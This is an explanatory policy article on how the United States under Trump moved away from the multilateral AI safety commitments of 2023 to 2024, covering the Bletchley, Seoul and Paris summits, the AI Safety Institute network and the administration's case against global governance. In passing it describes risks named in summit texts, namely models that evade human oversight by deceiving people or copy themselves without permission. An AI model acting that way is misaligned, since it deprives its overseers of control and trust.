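# The United States' 2025 turn against multilateral AI safety commitments

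## What the United States had agreed to before 2025

In 2023 and 2024 the United States, under President Joe Biden, helped create a set of international commitments on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Most were multilateral, meaning that many states made them jointly, and almost none were legally binding. The best known dealt with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the harm such models might do through misuse or loss of human control.

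Donald Trump returned to the White House on 20 January 2025. Within the year his administration had declined to sign the statement of an AI summit in Paris, removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute, and told the United Nations that it rejected global governance of AI, meaning centralised control by international bodies. How sharp a turn this was depends on what the United States had agreed to before. Going by their texts, its earlier agreements provided for a good deal of cooperation but obliged it to do very little.

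### Declarations and treaties

A political declaration is a text in which governments jointly state what they believe and what they intend to do. After leaders or ministers agree on the wording and the host publishes it, no further formal steps are required. A treaty, by contrast, creates duties in international law, and a state usually takes on those duties by ratifying the treaty some time after signing it.

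The United States signed one AI treaty in this period, the framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, drew it up. Article 30 makes the convention "subject to ratification, acceptance or approval", and it enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council member states, have "expressed their consent to be bound". Each party must adopt measures to give effect to the convention and report on them within two years. A party that wants to leave must give written notice and wait at least three months.

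None of the other American commitments has mechanisms of this kind. Their verbs are "affirm", "recognise", "encourage" and "resolve". A government that loses interest in such a text can stop following it without breaking any law or having to withdraw, but it risks its standing with the other governments and any joint work the text had started.

### From Bletchley to Vilnius

The first in a series of intergovernmental AI summits took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union took part, and all are listed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

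The states made modest commitments to address the risks. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of them, develop policies in their own countries, support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and meet again in 2024. The passages on policy gave states discretion. They would act "as appropriate", and their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances".

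A smaller group, which included the United States but not China, met on the second day to discuss testing. In the chair's statement, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together. The same ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration at the next summit.

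Two days before Bletchley opened, the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), the forum of large industrial democracies, had finished a parallel effort called the Hiroshima AI Process. In their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct, and called on AI developers to commit to the code, so most of the promises were for companies to make. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* provides "voluntary guidance" in eleven actions. Developers should test models before release, using both internal and outside testers, publish what the models can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and guard the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. They should test for risks including help with chemical, biological, radiological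 or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves.

The only task the governments took on themselves in the code was to develop proposals for monitoring whether companies followed it. That work continued after the Biden administration ended, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a reporting framework for the code on 7 February 2025, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) in *Hiroshima AI Process*.

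The United States led the drafting of a UN General Assembly resolution on artificial intelligence. Fifty-five states, including the United States, sponsored the draft of 11 March 2024, and the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 21 March. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, published by the UN's department of economic and social affairs (UN DESA), reports that more than 120 states backed the text by then.

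Much of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) concerns development, such as helping poorer countries with infrastructure, skills and access to the technology. On safety, the resolution encourages states to promote testing and risk mitigation before AI systems are deployed, using methods that work across borders. It covers only non-military AI. It is non-binding, as SC Media noted in *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*, and set up no new body.

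Its last paragraph matters most for what came later. In it, the Assembly acknowledged that the UN system "uniquely contributes to reaching global consensus" on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. An American-led text thus gave the UN a special place in the discussion of AI, but no power over AI. The United States was asking for "global governance" only in the broad sense of a joint framework, not central control, since the preamble stresses the urgency of a global consensus and of safeguards and standards that work internationally.

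The second summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024 and produced three documents, all included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders agreed to a declaration and an annexed statement of intent on the science of AI safety. The next day, ministers from twenty-seven countries and the European Union agreed to a longer statement. China is not listed among the countries that agreed to any of them.

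The leaders supported efforts "to create or expand" AI safety institutes, meaning public bodies that research and test AI models, and declared a "shared ambition" to link them in an international network. The ministers described the dangers in more detail, including models that could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or replicating without permission. They also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the following summit in France. This is the closest the text comes to a deadline, though the ministers called it only an "ambition". A government that agreed to this still accepted that it was partly responsible for defining an intolerable level of risk, and that it should do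 some of that work with others.

The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, alongside the United Kingdom, the European Union, Israel, Norway and several smaller European states. The Council of Europe called the convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI. In a release distributed by Publicnow (2024), the US government presented the convention's principles as ones the country had long supported.

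The convention has not bound the United States, because Washington never ratified it. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed twenty-one signatories and one ratification, which the European Union completed on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needed four more ratifications to take effect, and at least three had to come from member states of the Council because the European Union is not a member.

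Ratification would have had a limited effect on frontier AI. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each party chooses between applying the same principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Parties may exempt activities that protect their national security, and the convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

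### The AI Safety Institute and its network

Most of this cooperation required technical work, which the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) did on the American side. On 30 October 2023, in the same week as Bletchley, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. The order gave the Commerce Department responsibilities that its measurement and standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described in *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities* as a combination of "reporting requirements and voluntary measures". Two days later, the department announced that NIST would establish an institute to support those responsibilities, above all by evaluating the most advanced models (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023, carried by the broadcaster WKGC).

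US AISI was meant from the start to collaborate with similar bodies abroad, such as the British one, as the law firm Akin Gump told its clients in *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, later named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). The U.S. Department of Commerce's account of the first year after Biden's order also lists an AI safety consortium with about 280 members.

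Raimondo announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit, and the Commerce and State departments scheduled its first meeting for 20 and 21 November 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Inaugural Convening of International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco* (2024). The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the Seoul statement of intent as the network's founding document in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Germany and Italy had signed the statement but were not initial members, while Kenya was an initial member but had not signed. The other initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was absent here too, as Silicon UK pointed out in *US To Host International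 Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*.

US AISI became the network's first chair. The American fact sheet on the meeting, NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, lists what the members brought to San Francisco:

- a joint mission statement, with four areas of common work: safety research, good practice in testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development;
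- more than $11 million from governments and philanthropies for research on the risks of AI-generated content, of which the United States was putting in $3.8 million through its aid agency, USAID;
- a statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI, on the principle that assessments should be, among other things, transparent and reproducible;
- the results of a first joint test, which American, British and Singaporean experts led.

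The test is the best evidence of how far the cooperation had got. The three institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, hallucination and multilingual ability, and found that small differences in method could affect the results. This finding was useful to testers, but the exercise was a pilot of testing methods and did not cover the weapons or loss-of-control risks that ministers had described in Seoul. By then the network had been meeting for two days, and its American chair had two months left under the government that created it.

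The fact sheet shows that the Biden administration was also concerned with innovation and national security. Officials justified the network partly as a way to "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". On the same occasion, they announced a taskforce under US AISI to test models for national security risks, with members from the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, among others. The institute's job thus already included AI security (threats to the state and the public, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons) alongside its broader work on safety.

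### The orders of January 2025

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's AI order, through Executive Order 14148. The Biden order is item (ggg) in the list of revocations, according to a note to the US Code on Counsel Stack's page *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. Its stated policy, quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, is to "sustain and enhance" US global dominance in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order gave the president's advisers 180 days to produce an action plan. It also required officials to review every policy that stemmed from the Biden order and, where necessary, suspend or revise those that conflicted with the new policy, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing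 Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence*.

In a December 2025 order, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that he had revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".

Neither of the January orders withdrew the United States from any of the international texts. Withdrawal was unnecessary because the declarations were not legally binding and the treaty was unratified. The orders affected the commitments indirectly, through US AISI. The institute existed to support duties under an order that had now been revoked, and the review of policies stemming from that order let the new administration decide the institute's future. Without a working institute, there would have been nobody to carry out much of what Washington had promised in Seoul and San Francisco.

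### Main events since January 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office and revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 |
| 7 February 2025 | The OECD launches the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code |
| February 2025 | The United States declines to sign the Paris summit statement |
| 11 February 2025 | Canada and Japan sign the Council of Europe convention |
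| June 2025 | US AISI becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan |
| August 2025 | The UN General Assembly creates a Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| September 2025 | The United States tells the UN that it rejects global governance of AI |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order on a national policy framework for AI |
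| December 2025 | The United States and partner countries launch Pax Silica, a group to secure the supply chains behind AI |
| February 2026 | The United States endorses the New Delhi Declaration at the AI Impact Summit |
| 15 May 2026 | The European Union ratifies the Council of Europe convention |
| September 2026 | The Trump administration adopts "super intelligence" as its word for AI in general |

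## The Paris summit of February 2025 and the refusal to sign

The third summit in the series that began at Bletchley took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after the Trump administration took office. France hosted the summit and India co-chaired it. On the second day, dozens of countries endorsed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris statement), but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

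The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the summit's statement, but they seem to have had different reasons. The statement had very little to do with safety, although Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) described it as a safety declaration.

### A broader summit

France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit. According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, the new name reflected a shift from AI safety towards AI adoption. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a paper for EU member governments, lists five topics for the summit: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Britain had capped the Bletchley summit at 100 people from 30 countries, while more than 1,000 people from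 over 100 countries came to Paris. In CSIS's view, the larger attendance made consensus much harder but helped France attract investment.

People who worked on the dangers of frontier AI were on the margins of the summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who had expected it to continue Bletchley's work, said in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, that organisations presented work on security threats and company safety plans in hotels around the city, and that discussion of the new International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. Transformer's *Leaked* reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

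Negotiators had nearly finished the statement before the leaders arrived. The European Commission discussed drafts with EU member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and submitted a final version on 4 February. By the evening of 6 February, every member state had voted to endorse it, according to the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The first discussion took place six days before Trump's inauguration, so drafting began while Biden was still president.

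Transformer, a publication on AI policy, obtained a draft of the summit statement dated 30 January and predicted that American officials would probably not sign it, given its emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. The final text is almost identical, so if American or British officials asked for changes in the last twelve days, they got very few.

On 11 February the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for collective efforts on AI governance and standards. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reported that US Vice President JD Vance spoke next and left after his speech, missing the closing address by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The night before, according to Worldcrunch, Vance had walked out of the official dinner just before China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, began to speak.

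The list of signatories published with the statement by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) contains 58 countries, counting the Vatican, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. China, India, Japan and Canada all signed. The United States and Britain were the only G7 countries that did not sign, and also the only initial members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States chaired, that did not.

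Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the Paris list. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several Bletchley countries besides Britain and America refused to sign. Absence from the list does not prove refusal, since a government may be missing for other reasons. On the day, the French presidency said that more countries might still sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

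### What the signatories agreed to

The statement has six short paragraphs, most of which describe the summit or state shared aims. The signatories affirmed six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without market concentration; good outcomes for workers; sustainability; and better coordination of international governance. Three measures were meant to deliver on them:

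- A group of "founding members" had launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, to support shared data, computing power, auditing and training. Other signatories had no duty to join.
- Participants had discussed AI's energy use, for the first time at one of these summits, and welcomed an observatory on the subject with the International Energy Agency.
- They recognised a need to learn more about AI's effects on jobs, through a network of observatories.

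The paragraph on governance was more demanding. Participants "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly had outlined in its earlier Global Digital Compact. Signing therefore meant backing two new UN bodies on AI six months before the Assembly created them. This was probably the hardest line in the text for a government wary of the UN to accept.

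Other parts of the statement drew on work that the United States had supported. The signatories acknowledged the General Assembly's resolutions on AI and the G7's Hiroshima process. The statement's phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" also appears in the title of the resolution that American diplomats had steered through the Assembly in 2024.

The Paris statement has one three-sentence paragraph on safety. The signatories accepted that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and took note of the voluntary commitments made there. They promised only to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", roughly meaning the spread of false or manipulated content, and to continue work on transparency. The statement does not mention biological weapons, loss of human control, the testing of models before release, or the safety institutes.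 Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready before the Paris summit, but the statement neither includes any nor sets a new date for them.

Like the earlier summit declarations, the statement was not binding. The European Commission had told member states in November 2024 that any summit statement would be a "non-binding instrument", and the EU approved it as one.

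### The British refusal

A government spokesperson explained Britain's refusal the same day, saying that the government agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Ministers repeated this explanation to the House of Lords in February (Vallance, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*) and in a letter to a peer in July (Twycross, 2025).

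Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, but could not reach agreement on every part. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce. Since one of these was about sustainability, a dislike of environmental language is unlikely to explain Britain's refusal.

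The statement gives some support to both British complaints. It does not mention national security, and a footnote in the version the Council of the EU circulated on 7 February limits the whole text to civil uses of AI. That version also had a sentence about progress towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final text, the signatories merely take note of discussions in other forums, which is if anything vaguer.

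Still, the government never made clear what it had wanted instead. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. In April, Baroness Kramer asked in the Lords which words ministers had wanted removed. Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). The letter Twycross sent to a different peer three months later contains only the two general reasons.

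This left room for other explanations of Britain's refusal to sign. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), in *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, reported speculation that Britain mainly wanted to side with Washington. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* attributed the refusal to strategic alignment with the United States and to a British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Downing Street denied any American influence, and a spokesman said, "This isn't about the US" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, 2025). RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggested nearly the opposite, that Britain may have been defending what it had started at Bletchley.

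The public evidence does not settle which of these is right, and both could be partly true. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, complained to Transformer that the draft had nothing concrete on government testing of AI systems. He also said that if the United States did not sign, Britain should "strongly consider" staying out too. Bradley was not speaking for the government, but his comments show that someone could find the text too weak on safety and also want to stay close to Washington.

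### The American refusal

The United States gave no comparable explanation and, according to the Law Gazette, "declined to set out its reasons". Accounts of its motives rely on press reports of objections to the wording and on what commentators inferred from Vance's speech.

Second-hand reports of the American objections are fairly consistent. heise online's *AI summit in Paris* cites Politico as reporting that the Americans objected to language on sustainable and inclusive AI. CSIS wrote that Washington "reportedly chafed" at the emphasis on multilateralism and at the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted that the text not mention existential risk (the risk that AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), environmental effects or the United Nations.

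| Reported American objection | Source | What is in the final statement |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | *The Times*, cited by RUSI | Nothing |
| The environment and sustainability | *The Times*, cited by RUSI; Politico, cited by heise online; CSIS | "Sustainable" in the title, a priority on sustainability, and the energy observatory |
| The United Nations and multilateralism | *The Times*, cited by RUSI; CSIS | Assembly resolutions, the Global Digital Compact, the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel |
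| Inclusivity and diversity | Politico, cited by heise online; CSIS | "Inclusive" in the title, with references to gender equality and linguistic diversity |

The final text kept everything the Americans reportedly objected to except existential risk. The leaked draft of 30 January already had nothing on existential risk, so its absence from the final text is weak evidence that American pressure removed it. The other objections match what the administration was doing elsewhere. Worldcrunch noted that by the time of the summit, Trump had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization and was boycotting the UN Human Rights Council. The wording was therefore probably a real obstacle, although nobody outside the administration can say which objection would have been enough on its own to prevent the United States from signing.

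Some accounts, such as Hallam's, explain the refusal to sign by quoting Vance's speech, which is weaker evidence. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, criticised European digital laws, and cautioned other countries against technology from authoritarian states. Those arguments are good evidence of the administration's views on AI policy, but they have little to do with the Paris statement, which neither required governments to regulate AI nor mentioned the laws he criticised. His warning about authoritarian states was clearly aimed at China, which signed the statement. He may not have wanted to sign alongside Beijing, but that is a guess.

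Worldcrunch concluded that the real problem was "the worldview" and not the language. A weaker version of this claim fits the evidence better: the wording mattered because it stood for policies that the Trump administration opposed in general. The stronger version implies that the administration would have refused any joint declaration on AI, but it endorsed the one from New Delhi a year later.

The United States refused to sign the closing text, but its disagreement with the French hosts was narrower than the atmosphere suggested. CSIS judged that the Trump administration agreed with Macron's shift from rights and risks to opportunity, investment and limited regulation. Macron told the summit that he too wanted to cut red tape, though he insisted that some rules were necessary for people to trust AI.

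### Why "AI safety declaration" is misleading

Some of the harshest critics of the statement wanted governments to do much more about AI safety. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called the text extremely vague and unambitious and urged countries not to sign it. In a Taipei Times column (2025), its co-founder Max Tegmark described ambiguous pledges as a "step backwards" for international cooperation. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk".

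Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, criticised the summit as a whole, calling it a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by Anthropic. He said the next summit should prioritise three subjects. The first was keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states in AI, which meant paying more attention to the supply of chips. The second was dealing with security risks, including the use of AI to help with weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that act dangerously on their own. The third was preparing for large disruption to labour markets.

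On security, Amodei wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to make it easier to measure dangerous capabilities, including through outside evaluators, but the Paris statement provided for neither. He did not ask countries to withhold their signatures, and he was closer to Vance than to the French hosts on the need to stay ahead of authoritarian states.

Semafor's headline is therefore hard to defend. Its article more accurately describes the text as a call for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. A government that followed the Future of Life Institute's advice would have refused to sign out of concern for safety. France signed, although the leader of its summit had dismissed catastrophic risk. Britain, which had founded the summit series to address that risk, did not sign and cited security.

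The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, so a government that refused to sign also passed up a chance to endorse that earlier work. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, told the BBC that Britain was risking its credibility as a leader in safe AI. The BBC also reported that Vance wanted growth to come before safety, which gave grounds for doubting the American administration's interest in safety. But those grounds came from his speech and would have been the same if the United States had signed.

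### What the refusal shows about American policy

Signing would have required almost nothing of the United States, since the statement created no duties and much of it described things that other countries were doing. The administration still refused. Among the other initial members of the United States' own network of safety institutes, only Britain also declined to sign. The administration evidently cared about what its signature would appear to endorse. If the reports of its objections are right, it did not want to endorse UN work on AI, which the American-led resolution of 2024 had endorsed.

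The refusal is much weaker evidence about the US position on AI safety. The statement contained too little on frontier AI for a refusal to count as a rejection of safety work, and the United States did not withdraw from the Bletchley or Seoul texts in Paris. After the summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh still described the United States as the network's chair and said that American and British collaboration on testing frontier models was continuing. He thought that Washington might be easier to persuade to cooperate on a narrower set of security risks, without the wider social agenda of Paris. The refusal was equally consistent with that hope and with an administration that wanted no joint work on AI risk at all.

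## The administration's case: national rules instead of global governance

The Trump administration gave no formal reasons for refusing to sign in Paris, but over the next twenty months it explained at length why it preferred national rules for AI to international ones. Vance began making this case in his Paris speech, and America's AI Action Plan (the Plan) followed in July 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University attributes the Plan to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Kratsios made the case to the UN Security Council in September 2025 and at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. He and Trump both made it again at the UN in September 2026.

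These texts contain five arguments, some of which are much stronger against a global regulator than against the non-binding commitments the United States had made.

### What the administration rejects

On 24 September 2025, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected every attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). The U.S. government used almost the same words that year in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. It called attempts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and said that AI governance must respect national sovereignty.

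Kratsios's wording pairs central control with global governance, though global governance can also mean any joint framework, such as the American-led General Assembly resolution of 2024. He made this distinction harder to see five months later in New Delhi, when he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

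His reasons mostly concern control. He said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". But he told governments to avoid "purely symbolic" international efforts too, and he criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussion, for its "general atmosphere of fear". His objection therefore extended to some joint frameworks that had no power to control anyone, at least when the administration disliked their emphasis.

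The administration still supported some cooperation. In Paris, Vance welcomed international collaboration but objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, according to a University of Arizona account of his speech. The Plan supports "like-minded nations working together" on AI that reflects their shared values. Overall, the administration holds that governments may discuss AI but international bodies should not make rules for it, and that the United States should work mainly through groups of partners it leads.

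### Rules for speculative risks may protect large companies

Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Vance, in *Read*, a transcript published by the Spectator). *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), from the law firm Mintz, lists his four priorities: make American AI the global gold standard, avoid excessive regulation, remove ideological bias from AI, and ensure that AI benefits workers.

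Vance did not dismiss safety altogether. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a sympathetic opinion piece, quotes his caveat that his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

Vance said that the people who want aggressive regulation very often already have an advantage in the market. He argued that when a huge company requests a safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or only the company. Kratsios repeated the point in New Delhi and extended it to developing countries. He said that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" entrenches incumbents and keeps those countries from taking full part in the AI economy.

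The economic reasoning is sound. Testing, paperwork and legal advice are a relatively small expense for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but they can keep a start-up out of the market. A large company can therefore gain from a rule even though complying costs it money. If the harm the rule addresses never occurs, the public has less competition and no benefit in return.

The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to launch a technology without first proving it harmless. The free-market think tank contrasted this with the precautionary principle, which favours caution when harm is uncertain.

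All of this applies to binding rules. The declarations of Bletchley, Seoul and Paris are unlikely to have entrenched anyone, since they imposed no costs on companies. The G7's Hiroshima code included costly measures for developers, such as outside testing, but companies could ignore it.

Voluntary standards could harm competition indirectly. A standard may become a condition for government contracts or a model for legislation, and large companies can influence it during drafting, when few small ones take part. The thresholds for severe risk that ministers discussed in Seoul might have developed this way. But thresholds for the most capable models would have first affected the few companies able to build them. The danger to competition would have been greater if the thresholds had also restricted open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Plan encourages these models because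 start-ups can build on them without depending on a single supplier.

The word "speculative" is also too broad. At the Security Council, Kratsios grouped "so-called existential risk" with social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). But two months earlier he had signed the Plan, which warned of "novel national security risks in the near future" from the most powerful models, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Ministers in Seoul had named some of the same dangers. The two sides disagree mainly about the loss of human control and about who should deal with the risks they both accept.

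### Central control may lead to censorship and tyranny

Vance linked regulation to control over speech. He complained that American companies faced the EU's Digital Services Act and its rules on removing content and policing "so called misinformation" (Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*). He also accused hostile foreign governments of using AI to rewrite history and to watch and censor people.

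Kratsios also argued more generally against international control. He told the Security Council that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation and increases the danger of AI being used for "tyranny and conquest". In New Delhi he said that concerns such as climate and equity become "excuses for bureaucratic management and centralization".

He did not spell out the steps, but the argument probably runs as follows. People increasingly get their information through AI, so whoever decides which models may exist, or what they may output, has power over what people read and think. If one country abuses that power, people elsewhere can still build and use other models. A global regulator would leave them no such alternative, and authoritarian governments would have a say in running it.

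This is a serious argument against a global licensing authority. The administration was also responding to real calls for global governance. At the same Security Council meeting, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and wanted governments and platforms to detect and deter AI-generated deception in conflicts. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, who spoke just before Kratsios, supported a "central role" for the UN in governing AI.

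However, the administration's main example, the Digital Services Act, does not support its case against global governance. The Act is binding law that the EU's own institutions made for the EU's own market, and it did not come from an AI summit or the UN. The closest parallel in the Paris statement was a promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", a phrase that a government worried about censorship had some reason to dislike. But that worry has little bearing on whether countries should jointly test if a model can help someone make a pathogen.

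National governments can also use AI policy to influence speech. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) directs federal agencies to buy only from developers whose large language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risk. Officials who apply the purchasing rule have to decide which answers count as objective. Keeping such decisions at the national level preserves differences between countries, which is probably the best protection the case for national rules can offer, but it does not protect people from their own government.

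### International bodies may be slow, and China may influence them

The Plan's criticism of international bodies appears under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It names the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 group of large economies, the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency that sets technical standards) and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the internet's domain names. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio made three complaints about the work of these and other bodies:

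- too many of their efforts call for "burdensome regulations";
- some promote vague "codes of conduct" with cultural agendas that conflict with American values;
- Chinese companies have influenced some of them, in an attempt to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

Only the last complaint, about surveillance standards, concerns China. Tech Policy Press concluded that the administration was apparently more annoyed by the regulations and codes. The list of bodies supports that reading, since China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. The complaint about China is more plausible for the International Telecommunication Union, where companies take part in technical work, though the Plan does not identify the standards.

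It also does not identify the codes of conduct. If it refers to the Hiroshima code, the description fits badly, because that code is mainly about testing and security, and the United States helped write it.

The Plan's instruction to agencies is milder than its criticism. It directs the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, but does not tell them to leave any of these bodies. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, criticised the Plan's tone towards partners but welcomed its aim of countering China in these bodies (Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*).

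Kratsios talked more about bureaucracy than delay, but there is some evidence that binding international agreements are slow to take effect. Two years after the Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature, it still lacked the ratifications it needed to enter into force. The summit declarations were quicker because they were not binding. This is close to what Kratsios told governments in New Delhi, where he described international efforts as either purely symbolic or "a sacrifice of national self-determination".

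He left out technical cooperation, which is neither national rules nor global governance. American, British and Singaporean experts led a joint test of AI models in 2024 without needing a treaty, and none of the three countries gave up the right to make its own laws.

The argument about China has a further difficulty, because leaving a forum does not by itself reduce a rival's influence there. A government that stays away cannot amend a draft, nominate a chair or persuade undecided countries. Ma told the Security Council that China had promoted a General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity, had proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, and would offer developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. If the United States refused to take part, China would face less competition for those countries' support.

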